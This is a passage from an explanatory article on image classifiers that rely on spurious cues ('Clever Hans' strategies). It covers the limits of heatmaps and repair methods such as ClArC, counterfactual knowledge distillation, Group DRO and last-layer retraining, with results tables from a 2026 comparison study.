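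More suspicion also means more false alarms. Suppose that one network in ten relies on a tag, and that heatmaps highlight the tag for 90% of those networks and 60% of the others. Out of 100 networks, heatmaps would highlight the tag for 9 that rely on it and 54 that do not, so only 14% of the networks with a highlighted tag would rely on it. These percentages are invented, but Adebayo and colleagues' results for dogs suggest that the two rates can be close. Adding the tag to other pictures, as they did to compute the spurious score, would distinguish the networks that rely on the tag from those that do not.

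Researchers have nevertheless found cues that they did not suspect, such as the copyright tag on the horse pictures. The tag was visible in the picture they examined, and they could compare the explanation with a more sensible one, the deep model's heatmap. The padding around the aeroplanes was visible too, but they needed SpRAy to notice it.

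## What should be done with a classifier that relies on the wrong content?

Knowing that a classifier relies on a copyright tag isn't enough to decide whether to use it. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. A doctor who learns that a program suspects flu because of a patient's sneezing and headache can judge that one prediction, but a hospital considering buying the program needs to know how it will do on thousands of patients.

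A single prediction can be sound even if the model is not. The toy horse classifier gives the tagged photograph of a half-hidden horse a score of 1.7, which falls to −0.3 without the tag, so the prediction "horse" depends on the tag. If the horse were in full view, with a shape of 1, the score would be 2.1 with the tag and 0.1 without it. The tag would still contribute most to the score, but a user could act on the prediction because the other evidence would be enough to produce it.

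Ribeiro and colleagues used the same criterion in a simulation with product reviews. They declared a quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. Simulated users identified the trustworthy predictions more reliably with LIME explanations than with explanations from any of three other methods.

### From a heatmap to a decision not to deploy

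If someone sees a heatmap concentrated on a tag and concludes that nobody should deploy the classifier, they are making four assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The classifier uses the tag | The score changes when a tester removes or inserts the tag, but not when the tester edits other patches of the same size |
| It does so in many predictions | The same edits change the predictions for a large random sample |
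| The tag will be absent in use, or will accompany other labels | Knowledge of how the tag got into the data, and a sample of the inputs the classifier will receive |
| Performance will then be too low | Accuracy on labelled data from the place of use |

The heatmap is mainly evidence about whether the classifier uses the tag, and it can mislead even about that. An intervention test deserves more weight because it directly measures the tag's effect on the output. Testing on data from elsewhere can show how much performance falls, even if nobody has guessed the cue. But it doesn't identify the cause of a fall, and it misses any cue that is equally common in both places, such as chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

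Sometimes an explanation is enough to show that a classifier relies on the wrong content. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a data set in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. If an explanation lists that number as evidence, we can tell without testing the classifier on data from a second hospital that the number will be useless for new patients.

In other cases, the size of the problem matters. Suppose a fifth of horse pictures have a tag, and removing it makes the classifier miss 40% of those horses. If no pictures had tags, the classifier would miss an extra 8% of all horses, which a photo archive might accept. But one of Delzer and Bender's networks for the red squares was right on 97.5% of its validation pictures and only 51.1% of a balanced test set, where guessing would give 50%. A heatmap of one picture can't show whether a classifier would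 lose a little accuracy without its cue or fall to near chance.

### When is context acceptable?

Anders and colleagues note that whether a cue is acceptable often depends on what people expect of the model and on knowledge of the field. Water is acceptable evidence of boats for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but not for one that detects wrecks on beaches.

Even if a cue predicts well on new data, it is acceptable only if it stays reliable after people act on the predictions. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recounts the case of a model intended to set priorities for the care of pneumonia patients. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, which was true in the data only because they had received better care. Held-out patients from the same hospital would show the same pattern. But if doctors acted on the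 predictions and gave patients with asthma less care, the pattern would disappear and those patients would suffer.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious case, in which a classifier sorts rat ovarian follicles into "primordial" and "growing" so that researchers can test whether a chemical harms the ovaries. The layers of cells around the egg define the stage, but growing follicles are usually larger, so size alone gives high accuracy. Size might be an acceptable cue for counting normal follicles. But if a chemical changed the size of follicles without changing their stage, a classifier that relied on size would wrongly indicate that the chemical harmed their development.

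### What a clean heatmap leaves open

A heatmap concentrated on the follicle would look right whether the network counted cell layers or measured size. Bender and colleagues point out that attributions can fail to show a classifier's sensitivity to scale, position and colour, and can't highlight the absence of a feature. Many inputs lack the irrelevant cue, so their heatmaps can look fine even if the classifier relies on it for other inputs.

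The irrelevant cue that a classifier relies on may be absent from the developer's data. *Pruning Clever-Hans strategies*, a research summary from the Berlin institute BIFOLD, describes a hypothetical network that associates beaches with seals and therefore mislabels a cow on a beach. If a company adapts this network but has no beach pictures, neither its heatmaps nor its accuracy tests would reveal the problem. Clean heatmaps therefore don't prove that a classifier is sound, and testing should continue.

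### Changing the data

The most direct repair is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Developers can crop the tag out, paste it onto pictures from every category, or collect more horse pictures without it. They could also delete every tagged picture, but Anders and colleagues warn that this discards useful content too. Deletion would remove a fifth of the horse pictures, and when a cue appears in 98% of a category, it would leave only 2%.

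Explanations can guide the editing. In explanatory interactive learning, a person inspects explanations during training and marks the irrelevant parts of the inputs. The system then adds copies of those inputs to the training data, with noise or another pattern in place of the marked parts. This works better for cues with clear outlines than for differences in sharpness or colour. It can also leave other cues in place, just as the newsgroup classifier used people's names after the headers were removed.

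### Penalising attributions

Ross and colleagues leave the data alone and change the quantity that training minimises. Someone marks the parts of an input that should not matter, and training penalises large gradients there:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

Here A_d is 1 for a marked part d and 0 for any other, p_k is the confidence in category k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full formula also includes the usual penalty on large weights.)

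For the tagged photograph, the toy classifier's classification loss is −log 0.85 = 0.17. With the tag marked and λ = 1, the penalty is 1.91, so the total loss is 2.08. Reducing the tag's weight from 2.0 to 0.5 lowers the confidence to 0.55 and raises the classification loss to 0.60, but the penalty falls almost to zero, so the total falls to 0.60. Training therefore moves the classifier towards the smaller weight, and can then recover the lost confidence by increasing the weight on the horse's shape.

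Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. A small network classified 55% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96% when the pictures had no squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored its accuracy to the level without squares. On a simpler set of coloured pictures, the network switched rules reliably with annotations for only 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, as long as every training step included some of them.

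Validation accuracy can't guide the choice of λ when the validation data contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about the same size. They also offer a variant for people who don't know which parts of the input are irrelevant. It trains a network, marks the places with the largest gradients, and trains another network to avoid them. Repeating this produces several classifiers that rely on different parts of the input, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits, the second network avoided the squares, but some later ones began to use them again.

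The penalty needs a specific location to act on, and *From Hope to Safety* (2023) found that it taught networks to concentrate on the object only when the artefact was confined to one place. A low gradient also doesn't prove that the classifier has stopped using the cue, because the gradient is zero wherever the score has levelled off. Since people can manipulate attributions without changing the predictions, Anders and colleagues conclude that such penalties can't guarantee a repair. Removing the tag and measuring the score again would show whether the repair had worked.

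### Removing a cue from the internal representation

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced, works on a network's internal activations, so the cue needs no particular location. Developers collect pictures from one category, some with the cue and some without. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction v that represents the cue. (A linear classifier, like the one for the mannequin heads, can also supply it.)

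Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC, then inserts a step into the network that changes the activations a of every picture to

a′ = a − [v · (a − z)] × v

where z is the average for pictures without the cue and v has a length of one. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activations of (5, 5) for tagged horse pictures and (1, 2) for untagged ones. The difference is (4, 3), so v = (0.8, 0.6). A typical tagged picture at (5, 5) moves to (1, 2), where it looks like an untagged one to the rest of the network.

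But the step also changes pictures without a tag. If the second neuron also responds to the shape of a horse, a very clear, untagged picture of a horse might have activations of (1, 7). These become (−1.4, 5.2), so the network loses some real evidence. The method works best when the directions for the cue and the target concept are at right angles. Augmentative ClArC instead moves every picture towards the average for pictures with the cue. The network then needs further training, because it would otherwise tend to assign every picture to the category that the cue indicates.

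*From Hope to Safety* describes Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which trains the network further while penalising the squared change in its output when the activations move along the direction v. Unlike the projection, the penalty can apply to selected categories, which is useful because a network may use the same internal feature legitimately elsewhere, like the one that responded to both watermarks and a puma's whiskers. In that study, RR-ClArC gave the best balance between accuracy on pictures with and without the cue, but some loss of accuracy on clean pictures is likely when the cue's direction overlaps with useful ones.

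All of these methods need examples of the cue. BIFOLD's summary describes a method for unknown cues, explanation-guided exposure minimization. It runs clean data through the network, records how active each neuron is, and permanently turns down those that are rarely active. In one test, networks had learned to associate coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions with one diagnosis. Turning down the neurons that clean photographs did not activate made errors caused by the patches much less likely. The method can also weaken neurons that are useful for rare but legitimate inputs.

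### Generating counterexamples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) fills in the combinations that the training data lack. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced it and used the ovarian follicles as a practical case. A generative model alters each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the target concept has really changed.

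Suppose a hair-colour classifier has seen very few blond men and treats a masculine face as evidence against "blond". When the generative model edits a picture of a blond woman so that the classifier labels it "not blond", it may produce a blond man. The teacher doesn't have to name the cue in advance, only to see that the hair is still blond, and the method then adds the picture to the training data with the label "blond". If the hair had turned brown, the edit would have changed the relevant feature, and the version of the method that Delzer and Bender tested would have discarded the picture. After enough such additions, being male predicts hair colour less strongly in the training data, and the developers retrain the classifier.

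### Two methods that use no explanations

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rule that fails on a few examples can still look good. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data into groups, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and minimise the loss of the worst group:

minimise over models: the maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

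Suppose 98% of the examples fit a pattern. One model has a loss of 0.1 on these and 2.0 on the rest, for an average of 0.14. A second has losses of 0.3 and 0.4, for an average of 0.30. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average is lower, while this method, called Group DRO, selects the second because its worst loss is 0.4 instead of 2.0.

The method can fail if a large network memorises the exceptions, because training loss is then close to zero in every group, leaving little to improve in the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues prevent this by stopping training early or strongly penalising large weights. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then accuracy in the worst group, in percent. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and the cue is the presence of words such as "never".

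| Data set | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA, hair colour | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Worst-group accuracy rises substantially, while average accuracy falls by one to four points. Early stopping alone was not enough, since it reduced worst-group accuracy under ordinary training to 6.7% on Waterbirds. But Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so someone must already know the cue and have recorded where it occurs.

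In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a much smaller repair, retraining only the last layer, can be enough. They trained a network on waterbird pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on pictures with mixed backgrounds but 94% when plain grey replaced the background. The network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained without the spurious correlation, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

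Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the rest of the network and retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. This takes minutes, but it works only if the earlier layers have learned the target concept. The waterbird network was pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped, although they found similar results without pretraining on several tasks. They recommend retraining on examples the network has not seen.

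Newer methods reduce the need for group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives each training example its own weight and needs group labels only for the validation data. Its worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded that of several methods that use group labels for all the training data.

### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods under harsher conditions, with few pictures and a very strong spurious correlation. They used five data sets:

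| Data set | Target concept | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Each of these except Follicles came in two versions of 1,000 pictures each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of each class's pictures, so each class had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures in which it didn't. In the asymmetric version, one class had the same 98% to 2% split and the other was split evenly, so only one group was that small. Follicles had 1,507 pictures with a naturally occurring correlation, and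 its smallest group had 93 training pictures.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, from scratch on each version and applied every repair to the same trained network. Each cell gives average group accuracy, the mean over the four combinations of class and cue, then the accuracy of the worst group. DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods had the true group labels.

| Data set | Unrepaired | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
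|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
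| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
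| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine tests, and the explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two. In mean worst-group accuracy, however, Group DRO did about as well as P-ClArC, and CFKD was only three points ahead of RR-ClArC. CFKD's mean was just 63.4%, on tasks where guessing gives 50%, so most of these networks still made many mistakes on the exceptions.

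CFKD failed on the asymmetric cancer data, where average group accuracy did not change and worst-group accuracy fell. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated tissue pictures but could not tell what was wrong with them, because that required an expert in the field.

Some of the conditions favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. The teacher judged four generated pictures for each of the 1,000 originals, so a person would have had to make about 4,000 judgements. DFR had to reuse training pictures, against its inventors' advice. In most tests it had only 32, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so DFR could learn little from them. On Follicles, where it had 372 pictures, DFR came within about a point of CFKD. Group DRO's inventors designed it for training a network from the beginning, but here it started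 from one that had already memorised most of the exceptions.

The study is also not an independent test of the explanation-based methods, because Bender helped to develop CFKD and members of the same group at the Technical University of Berlin helped to develop P-ClArC. Delzer and Bender published their code, so other groups can check how much these choices matter.

### The 2025 counterexample paper

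Bender and colleagues' 2025 paper reports the same average group accuracies as the 2026 paper for CFKD, P-ClArC and Group DRO on the symmetric data sets and Follicles. (It gives the strength of the correlation as 0.96, the correlation coefficient for a 98% to 2% split.) The two papers share authors and evidently some experiments, so their agreement isn't a replication. They differ on DFR, which scored 73.3% on Follicles in 2025 and 82.7% in 2026, reducing CFKD's lead over it from 10.6 points to 1.2.

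The 2025 paper is more useful for its new results on CFKD. The method still worked when the cue matched the class in every training picture, which leaves DFR no exceptions to learn from. It also helped a simple classifier that used features from UNI, a foundation model for tissue images. On the cancer data, that classifier rose from 70.6% to 75.2% with CFKD, compared with 73.6% with DFR. The smaller gain suggests that CFKD helps less when a network starts with good features, though this was only one data set.

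CFKD's success depends on the teacher. A human teacher improved the classifier for the squares, though less than the network teacher did, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance, so the improvement came from the teacher's knowledge and not just from extra pictures. CFKD also depends heavily on having a picture generator that suits the task. With three other ways of generating the pictures, accuracy on the cancer data was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than the unrepaired network's 55.3%.

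### Who supplies the group labels?

Every method in the 2026 comparison except CFKD needs labels showing which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the repairs with labels from SpRAy, the automated search for groups of similar heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions. The table gives average group accuracy with the true labels, then with SpRAy's.

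| Data set | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

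Most scores fell, and RR-ClArC left the follicle classifier worse than before the repair. The labels were nearly perfect for the squares but poor for subtler cues. Only 20% of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy assigned to the rare watermark group belonged there. For hair colour, it grouped pictures by background instead of gender. In some of the cancer data, it picked out a black bar across a few pictures, which may have been another spurious cue but was not the one the researchers were looking for.

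Even the usable labels required a lot of manual work, because automatic clustering almost never worked. Delzer and Bender tried many settings, then drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. They knew the cue, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same labels. People had the same difficulty with unknown cues in the 200-person study of dog classifiers.

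### Choosing a repaired classifier

A developer who tries many versions of a repair also has to decide which to keep. With two validation pictures in each group, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one picture changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A network that guesses on the four exceptional pictures in a symmetric set has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right. A developer who tried 100 such networks would find about six that got all four right by chance.

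This probably explains some odd results in the comparison, such as P-ClArC's higher score on Follicles with SpRAy's faulty labels than with the true ones. Delzer and Bender used validation accuracy to choose a version that scored 76.6% on the test data, although computing the cue's direction differently would have given 81.1%. RR-ClArC was affected more because it has more settings to tune, and small changes in them had large effects. Group DRO has few settings, which may be why its gains were steadier.

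CFKD uses a different measure, feedback accuracy, which is the share of generated pictures in which the teacher agrees that the target concept has changed. This share is high if a repaired smile classifier changes its answer only when the mouth changes, and low if changing the watermark is still enough to change the answer. The measure doesn't need group labels, but its reliability depends on the teacher and the generated pictures.

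Collecting more exceptions would give DFR and Group DRO more examples to learn from, make the direction of a cue easier to estimate, and make validation more reliable. Developers could also keep some exceptions out of both training and validation, and use them to check whether the repaired classifier still relies on the cue or now relies on a substitute.
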